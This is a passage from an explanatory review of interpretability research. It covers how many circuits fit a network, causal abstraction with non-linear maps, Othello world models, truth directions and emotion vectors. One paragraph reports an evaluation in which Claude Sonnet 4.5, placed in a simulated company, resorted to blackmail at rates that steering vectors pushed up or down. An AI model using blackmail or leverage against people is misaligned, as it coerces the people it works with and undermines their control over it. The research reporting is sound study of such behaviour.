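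As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. But scale and realistic data didn't obviously help. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

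An obvious response is to prefer the smallest circuit. In these experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a tiny example in which it selects the wrong ones. A network copies its input $X$ to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, as does a circuit with only B, and both are smaller than the correct account. They fail once we also set single units to 0:

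| Account | $X = 1$ | $X = 1$, A set to 0 | $X = 1$, B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with only B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the simplest mechanism gave the wrong answer, and two further experiments settle which one is right. They can do this because there are only a few candidate mechanisms and we can tell where their predictions differ.

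### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers have to look for alternatives more narrowly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes searches in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The searches kept the task the same but varied the statistics of the input, and they returned circuits with different components that could replace one another. If that is typical, alternative circuits differ mostly in their components and much less in what they compute.

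*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a more worrying result. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis itself, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This suggests that two careful groups could study one model on the same task and report circuits that behave differently. The finding doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because the two studies varied different things.

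Whether the mechanism is unique also seems to depend on the question the model is asked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from three families of language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

A circuit can also be reproducible and still tell us little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should also be consistent across inputs for one task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components were consistent, but circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily because they shared most of their MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also changed from input to input.

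### When any algorithm fits any network

The number of algorithms that fit also depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. A variable rarely corresponds to a single unit, so DAS, the search method that found the disputed direction in layer 8, rotates the activations before matching variables to the new coordinates. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the map from activations to coordinates can be any reversible function.

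They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

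The adder shows roughly why this is true. Suppose we insist that $L$ holds $x + y$. We relabel each activation as a pair, consisting of the value of $x + y$ and everything else about the input. An interchange intervention combines the source's sum with the base's "everything else". Most of these combinations don't belong to any real input, so we are free to assign each one an activation that makes the network output what the algorithm requires. The score is then perfect because of how we chose the map, whatever $L$ really holds.

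Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models for the indirect-object task. Their algorithm's one variable was whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The researchers also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learn the task, a case the theorem does not cover. Small random networks for the task with two pairs reached an IIA of over 80%.

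One algorithm's score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first input, then computes the answer from that copy and the other inputs in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute the score to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, so a perfect map may exist but be hard to find.

### Restrictions that give the test content

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and during training their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. We would hope a test of mechanism behaves this way, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also "learn the task" to some extent. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly,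 which a linear map would miss.

Testing on new material is a simpler restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names. This test should be routine, but it only works if researchers vary the right thing, since the same maps had scored well on unseen sentences with familiar names.

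Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A separate direction in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that mixes the neuron with this direction can make gender appear to control the verb.

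Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (2, −1). We patch the sum of the two numbers from the "woman" run into the "man" run and keep their difference at −1. The sum changes from −3 to 1, so the new values are (0, 1). The model now continues with "are", although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

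This resembles the dormant routes of the previous section, but here the verb direction is active on ordinary prompts, and the patch joins two unrelated concepts. In the invented case the mistake is easy to catch. If gender set the verb, the model would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are" without any patch, and it doesn't. Real cases may be harder to notice. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

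*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the 2025 theorem to an old worry in philosophy that a loose enough definition of "implementing" a computation makes the idea trivial. The theorem shows that causal requirements, which philosophers had hoped would solve the problem, aren't enough by themselves. One possible remedy is to allow only "natural" ways of matching parts of a network to variables, but this would require saying what makes a match natural.

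The test becomes informative again if researchers fix a limited family of maps before they see the scores, test the result on new names and new kinds of sentence, and check the algorithm against ordinary behaviour. Running the search on randomised networks also helps. These steps reduce the number of explanations that fit the evidence, but they don't guarantee that only one is left.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

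Joshi and colleagues argue that a reported result should include what remains undecided. They want researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to find (the "estimand"), the interventions they use, and the set of explanations that those interventions can't distinguish (the "equivalence class").

For the adder, the quantity is the output after we copy a value into $L$. If our only intervention uses the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the equivalence class contains $x + y$, $y + z$ and $x + z$, because all three predict 12. Adding the source (4, 5, 9) splits the class. If the output is 12, only $x + y$ remains. If it is 15, either $y + z$ or $x + z$ could be right, and we would need another source to decide between them. A report that said only "the intervention had the predicted effect" would omit which candidates remain.

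In the earlier example of refusal, results at each level of Pearl's scale support different claims:

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal or affects it at all |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal in the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
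| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Refusal is associated with a layer's activation if $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is refusal and $h$ is the activation. An intervention replaces the activation with $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid \text{do}(h = \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. Intervening doesn't by itself leave only one mechanism that fits the evidence. Even if replacing the layer's activations makes the model refuse every time, replacing another layer's activations could have the same effect, or the change could be acting on general politeness, with refusal as one of its effects.

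How small the class has to be depends on what researchers want to do. To classify prompts as harmful or harmless, they only need to recover the activations up to a change of coordinates that keeps the two groups linearly separable. To steer a model, they may need only the subspace that contains a group of related concepts. To edit one piece of knowledge, they have to separate it from its neighbours.

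The data can limit which concepts a method can separate. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, however well it fits the data. Separating them requires pairs in which one changes without the other. The framework is practical because researchers can use it to identify which data are missing when a result may not be unique.

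### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An experiment on a real model can narrow the candidates only with the help of assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route.
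- **Metric sufficiency:** the score reflects the causal property that the claim is about.

Earlier examples from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small show a problem with each of them: the backup heads, the normally closed route in layer 8, and the head that went undetected when effects were measured by probability.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see whether they stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't discuss them at all. Five papers treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so to some extent. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods. One person classified the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem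 is.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which wouldn't normally reveal such a section in the body of a paper. The result therefore shows only that the abstracts don't mention one. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The number of papers that treated a score as sufficient support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

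Lin and Liu's criticism relies partly on hindsight, since they fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the problem of parallel routes that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. But their proposal is modest. They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They expect some authors to respond with boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false.

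### A precise score for more than one account

Measuring how well an algorithm matches a network is a separate problem from showing that only one mechanism fits. Suppose a proposed algorithm matches a network in 960 of 1,000 random interventions. The true IIA might be somewhat lower than 96%, because another sample could have given a different number. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a method for bounding this error.

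It first defines the score as an average, $\theta$, over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so the true IIA in the example is at least about 0.917.

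In practice, people check results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which invalidates that guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. One version also narrows when the results vary little, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple version to certify a score.

Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean behaviour that came back when the circuit's heads received their clean outputs:

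| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Both results are sound, and together they show the limits of certification. The three heads are Name Movers, whose clean outputs already reflect what earlier heads computed. A larger circuit would explain much more about how the model finds the right name, but the scores are nearly equal. More tests would narrow the intervals around 0.964 and 0.972 without showing which heads belong in the mechanism. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and leaves identification unsolved.

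The certified number also depends on the interventions. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then compared the smaller network with the original. Their outputs matched 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

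Some researchers doubt that searching for a unique mechanism is worthwhile. Joshi and colleagues discuss an argument by Neel Nanda and others for "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges a method by how well it does on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. On this view, a direction in activation space that reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests is useful whether or not the model normally uses it to refuse. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

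Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real one. Suppose we believe that $L$ in the adder holds $x + y$, and we set it to 10 to make the output $10 + z$. If $L$ actually holds $y + z$, the output is $x + 10$, which equals $10 + z$ whenever $x = z$. A test set made only of such inputs would never reveal the mistake. Similarly, some edits to language models stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and some probes fail on new kinds of text.

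This reply is strong when people will use a method in conditions they can't test beforehand, as with attacks nobody has invented yet. It is weaker when they can sample the real conditions directly. A company that wants to filter spam can measure how well a probe detects this week's spam and retrain it next week. Even then, knowing the mechanism would help predict when the probe will stop working.

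We may also be able to answer some questions about mechanisms without describing them fully. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without describing how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether the similarity of the variants' activations reveals which network they came from. If it doesn't, the networks' equivalence score is close to 1.

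One test of this method used networks that decide whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. It compared 100 networks for each of six handwritten algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Comparisons within the sorting group averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method still requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter to the behaviour, so some of the uncertainty about circuits carries over to its results.

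A different objection is that people choose the variables. We described the adder in terms of $x + y$ because we find partial sums natural, and someone else might have chosen differently. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this, and give the example of a method that compresses recordings into two numbers, $s$ and $m$, which we would like to call "speech" and "music". The recordings can be reconstructed equally well from $s + m$ and $s - m$, so the labels are our choice unless further data or assumptions favour one pair.

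But only part of the description is a matter of choice. We could say that $L$ holds $x + y$ or $2(x + y)$, and translate every intervention from one scale to the other without changing a prediction, so the two descriptions belong to the same equivalence class. We can't translate $x + y$ into $y + z$ this way, because they predict different outputs for some sources, and experiments with those sources can distinguish them.

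The available experiments determine how fine the classes are. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Someone without a magnet would have no reason to describe them differently. Joshi and colleagues therefore worry that researchers who test only the variables people already have words for may overlook parts of the computation that affect the model's behaviour but have no familiar name.

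## When does an intervention show what an internal state represents?

An intervention can show that an internal state affects a network's output. To show that the state represents something, such as a square on a game board or the truth of a sentence, researchers also need to know how it varies across inputs and how the rest of the network uses it. Some of the best evidence comes from a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the real board from the moves and compare it with the internal state.

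### Conditions for representation

If raising one number inside a weather model makes it predict rain, the number might stand for humidity, the season, or nothing that people have a word for. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

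The usual measure of information is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when we learn another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A disc that is equally likely to be black or white has an entropy of 1 bit. If the sign of an activation matches the disc's colour 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries 0.53 bits about the colour.

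It is easy for one thing to carry information about another. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about which inks the printer had. Mutual information is symmetric, so a fire carries as much information about its smoke as the smoke does about the fire, yet nobody would say that the fire represents the smoke. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point about networks, whose states can share a lot of information with something outside the network without representing it.

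The second condition requires the output to change in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent. If the number in the weather model stands for humidity, raising it should change the forecasts for rain, fog and drying laundry as damper air would. An effect unrelated to humidity would be like using the map to mop up spilled milk, which isn't using it as a map.

The possibility of error matters because a state that represents whatever activates it can never be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of objects that look like faces. Suppose they cause the same activity as real faces in a brain area that responds to faces. We can say the activity represents "a face or something like one" and so is not mistaken. To call it a mistake, we have to assume something about what the activity is for, such as that recognising real faces matters more to the animal.

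Yetman doesn't require this third condition. Harding wants correct representations to explain success and misrepresentations to explain failure. But a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about every other road. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they don't show that errors are uninformative. We can call the second map wrong only because we already take it to be a map of Toronto.

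### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its starting weights encoded that C4 is next to C5.

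After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction in new games only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. So the activations carried information about the board, most of which came from training.

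To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the internal board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. When they edited only one layer, the next layer partly restored the original classification because it still received unedited information, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth through the last.

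Suppose three neighbouring squares in a line hold a black disc, then a white disc, and the third is empty. If it is black's turn, black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit changes the white disc to black in the network's internal state, the move no longer traps anything along this line, so the network should stop predicting it unless it traps a disc in another direction.

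For each edited board, Li and colleagues counted its legal moves, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. They tested 1,000 boards that could arise in a real game and 1,000 that no legal game reaches:

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
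| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since the two lists are equally long, each wrong prediction counts twice. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about six wrong moves per 100 boards.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state that the probe reads. Random damage to the network would change its predictions, but it wouldn't produce the legal moves for a specific different board. The edits were also fitted to the probe's reading rather than to the moves, so their success can't be explained by a search for the desired output, as it could be for some of the edits discussed earlier.

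### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear form, because linear probes never got the error rate below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler, linear code, in which the network classes discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and this code lets it apply the same rule to each.

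Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then the code for "mine" or "yours" is

$$m = c \times t$$

A given value of $m$ means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from it. Linear probes for black, white and empty were only 75% accurate, while probes for mine, yours and empty were 99.6% accurate.

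With this code, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

Both kinds of edit worked about equally well, although the researchers described them differently. On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to yours or from yours to mine, so we can't tell from the resulting moves which distinction the network encodes. To find out, we have to follow one disc across several turns. If the disc stays black while the activation along the "mine" direction rises and falls from turn to turn, the activation doesn't represent the colour black.

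Information about the board can also be present without being used. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of the network. Even one with one layer and one head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing the board representation in these networks didn't change the moves as expected. In the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers also failed, although probes there were about 99.5% accurate, probably because little computation remains at that point to turn a board into a list of moves. A network with four layers and one head did use its board representation.

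### Several games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once to see whether the networks would represent the two boards separately. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped row. In another, trapped discs disappear, and players may move to any square next to one of their own discs.

For each pair of games, Chawla and colleagues trained one set of probes on standard Othello and another on the variant. They edited the board in one game with vectors from the other game's probes. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probes. This was true even for the variant with disappearing discs, where the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar (average cosine similarity about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction). So a direction for "this square holds my disc" seems to have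 the same role under different rules.

Which game's rules the model applied depended on a separate circuit. Some move sequences are legal both in standard Othello and in the variant that flips only the outermost discs, but lead to different boards. After such sequences, Chawla and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to next moves that are legal in only one of the games. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 0.48 of that probability. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 0.68, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0.01.

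The variant with disappearing discs provides an example of a natural error, one that occurs without anyone editing the network. Its games almost never stay legal in standard Othello past the twelfth move, so the network had practically no training on games that do. When Chawla and colleagues tested it on such games, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. If the moves came from the variant, the network's internal board would be wrong for the game in progress.

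An edited board is wrong in a similar way. The edit doesn't change the real position, which the moves so far still determine. The network's predictions now fit a different board, which in half of Li and colleagues' tests couldn't arise in a legal game. The experiment therefore shows what controls the network's moves, but it provides no evidence about the state of any game. The researchers used the rules to compute that separately. Without knowing the rules, they could still have learned from the same edits how to control the predictions, but they couldn't have checked whether the internal board was correct.

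### Does the Othello network contain a world model?

People often say that such a network has a "world model", without agreeing on what this means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data that someone records about it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a read-out $g$ and a simplified description of the world $\varphi$ such that

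$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In Othello, $w$ is the game in progress, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, and $\varphi(w)$ is the board as the next player would describe it. The equation requires that reading the activations give the same board as looking at the game itself. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, or almost anything would qualify. For $g$, simple often means linear.

Several further conditions exclude trivial cases and describe how much of the output depends on the model:

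| Term | What it requires | The Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple read-out of the input gives the same description | Yes for the owner of a disc, no for whether a square is empty |
| Emergent | No equally simple read-out of the output gives it | Almost certainly |
| Causal | The description predicts some aspect of the output, including after edits | Yes, for the legal moves |
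| Causally complete | The description determines the whole output | No |

Emptiness fails the first condition because a square outside the centre stays empty until its token appears in the input, so a linear function of the input can detect whether the square is empty. The second condition is hard to test directly, but many different boards allow the same legal moves, so a list of legal moves doesn't generally determine the board.

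The board representation doesn't fully explain the network's moves, because the network seems to have other ways to find them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end, and the network may use shortcuts when few squares are left. It still uses the board then, since edits late in the game left an average of only 0.112 errors. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. They also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only these.

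Their definition covers states of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network can satisfy it without a correct account of what causes what. It also requires somebody to supply $\varphi$, which is easy for Othello but harder for most things people care about. In one of their examples, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that followed the sentiment of the text, and fixing its value made the network write positive or negative reviews. They describe this neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but the people who judged the sentiment could see only the text. A review by someone paid to praise a product they hated would show whether the neuron follows the writer's feeling or the wording. It is hard to see how it could follow anything except the wording.

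### Truth directions

Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". One way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

Marks and Tegmark derived a direction from statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on translations from Spanish. The prompt gave two statements labelled as true or false, followed by one for the model to label. Adding the direction while the model processed a false statement, such as that "fruta" means "goat", should make it answer "TRUE". Subtracting it during a true statement should make it answer "FALSE". They normalised the effect as in activation patching, so a score of 1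 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse when the direction is subtracted.

A repeat of the test used a direction unrelated to facts, taken from non-factual text whose last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely.

| Source of the direction | 13-billion-parameter model: false to true | True to false | 70-billion-parameter model: false to true | True to false |
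|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The second direction also changed many answers, so a large effect on the answers doesn't show that a direction stands for truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest the second direction had this effect because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. But when a sentence contains "not", the likely version can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model's most likely country is France. On data where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated, probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. The evidence that the first direction is more closely related to truth therefore comes mainly from how it varies across statements.

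Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed". To tell these apart, we would need false statements that many people believe, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how such a direction could arise from predicting text. Suppose half of all documents contain only true statements and half contain only false ones. A model can predict the next statement much better if it uses whether the earlier ones were true, because otherwise the best it can do is give the true completion a probability of 50%. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer, trained on data where true statements tend to occur together, first memorised individual facts and later learned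 to separate true from false along a line. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

This explains why training could produce a truth direction, but what the direction tracks depends on the content of the documents. If nearly all of them repeated the same error, the error would probably end up on the "true" side. Pushing activations along the direction changes how the model labels a sentence about Spanish, but it doesn't change whether the sentence is true. For an unsettled question, such as whether a new drug works, the direction could at most show how the model classifies the claim.

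The edits also do not show that the model *believes* the altered statement. Yetman describes a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief-like state should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model did not meet this condition in at least one case. Its activations for true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", whereas the two directions agreed in the 70-billion-parameter model.

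Showing use and coherence would require broader tests. Someone who believed that "fruta" meant "goat" would misread menus as well as label the sentence true, but Marks and Tegmark tested only whether their edits changed the label. The Eiffel Tower edit provides broader evidence because it changed the travel directions as well as the tower's stated location.

### Emotion concepts

Researchers at Anthropic ran similar experiments on emotions, reported in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a reply by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), summarises and criticises the results. According to the reply, the Anthropic team found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations varied with the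 emotional content of the conversation.

The team then changed the model's activations along some of these directions in a simulated company where the model could use blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross report that interventions with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors could raise the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% or reduce it to 0%.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They set aside the question of consciousness and don't claim that the model feels anything. Because the experiment measured behaviour, it supports no claim beyond functional emotions.

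Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" goes too far, and would say instead that the model has learned to represent emotional concepts. Their first reason is that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in people in different situations, whereas the model's vectors are consistent. Their second is that human emotions reorganise how a person thinks, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and Goldenberg and Gross see nothing like this in the model.

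Their first reason is hard to reconcile with their view that emotions don't require any particular physical form. If a group of people can have an emotion, as they argue, it's unclear why a consistent vector should be evidence against an emotion.

The second reason depends on facts researchers could measure. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the structure of the network's computation is fixed, but the attention weights aren't. These weights depend on the activations, and earlier experiments on GPT-2 small showed some heads changing where other heads attend. So an emotion vector could narrow the model's attention, and researchers could check this by comparing attention weights with and without the intervention. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept sustained changes of this kind, across several parts of the system, as evidence of emotion.

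Comparisons with people also need separate evidence. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model.

It is also unclear whether an emotion vector represents the emotion of the user, a character in the text, or the assistant that the model is playing. In the blackmail scenario, a change in any of these could plausibly change what the model writes. Conversations in which a calm assistant helps a desperate user, or writes a story about a desperate character, would help to distinguish them.

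## Does a network that predicts well contain a correct causal model of the world?

A network can predict its subject almost perfectly while containing a wrong causal model of it, or none. Theorems show that any agent able to cope with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. But researchers have trained networks that forecast orbits very accurately and still imply absurd laws of gravity. These results are compatible because accurate forecasting doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

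### Three causal graphs

"The causal model in a network" can refer to any of three graphs. The graph of the computation has an arrow wherever one activation affects another. The encoded graph contains the causal relations that the network represents as true of its subject matter. The graph of the world contains the causal relations that actually hold.

Suppose a city sends out two snowploughs for every centimetre of snow, and the average night brings 5 cm. A small network receives the number of ploughs on the road, $n$, and a flag $d$, which is 1 if the ploughs are out for a drill and 0 otherwise. It computes a gate $g$ and then predicts the snowfall:

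$$\text{predicted snowfall} = g \cdot \tfrac{n}{2} + (1-g)\cdot 5$$

In network A, the gate is always 1. In network B, it is $1-d$, so the network ignores the ploughs during a drill and predicts the average.

| Situation | Network A | Network B | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ploughs, ordinary night | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 ploughs, drill | 10 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

If the training data contain no drills, both networks predict perfectly, and nothing in the data favours B.

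We know every step of both computations. In each, an arrow runs from the number of ploughs to the predicted snowfall, because the network calculates in that order. But only A encodes sending out ploughs as a cause of snow. B's encoded graph has no arrow from ploughs to snow, and in the world the arrow runs from snow to ploughs. So even a complete graph of the computation doesn't show what the network encodes about snow or how the weather works.

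We had to ask about an intervention, the drill, to tell the encoded graphs apart. A network that receives only the number of ploughs cannot represent that question, and it may not encode any causal graph of its subject.

### Reading causal structure from attention

Some researchers think next-token prediction produces a causal model. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to read one from the attention weights in a transformer's last layer.

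They start from a resemblance between two equations. In a linear structural causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, so $X = GX + U$, where $G$ holds the direct effects and $U$ the noise. Solving for $X$ gives the first equation below. The second describes an attention head, whose output $Z$ is a matrix of attention weights $A$ times a matrix of transformed token vectors $V$:

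$$X = (I-G)^{-1}U, \qquad Z = AV$$

Rohekar and colleagues treat $V$ as the noise and $Z$ as the variables. They divide each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry and equate the result with $(I-G)^{-1}$. The entries of this matrix are the total effects, direct and indirect, of earlier tokens on later ones.

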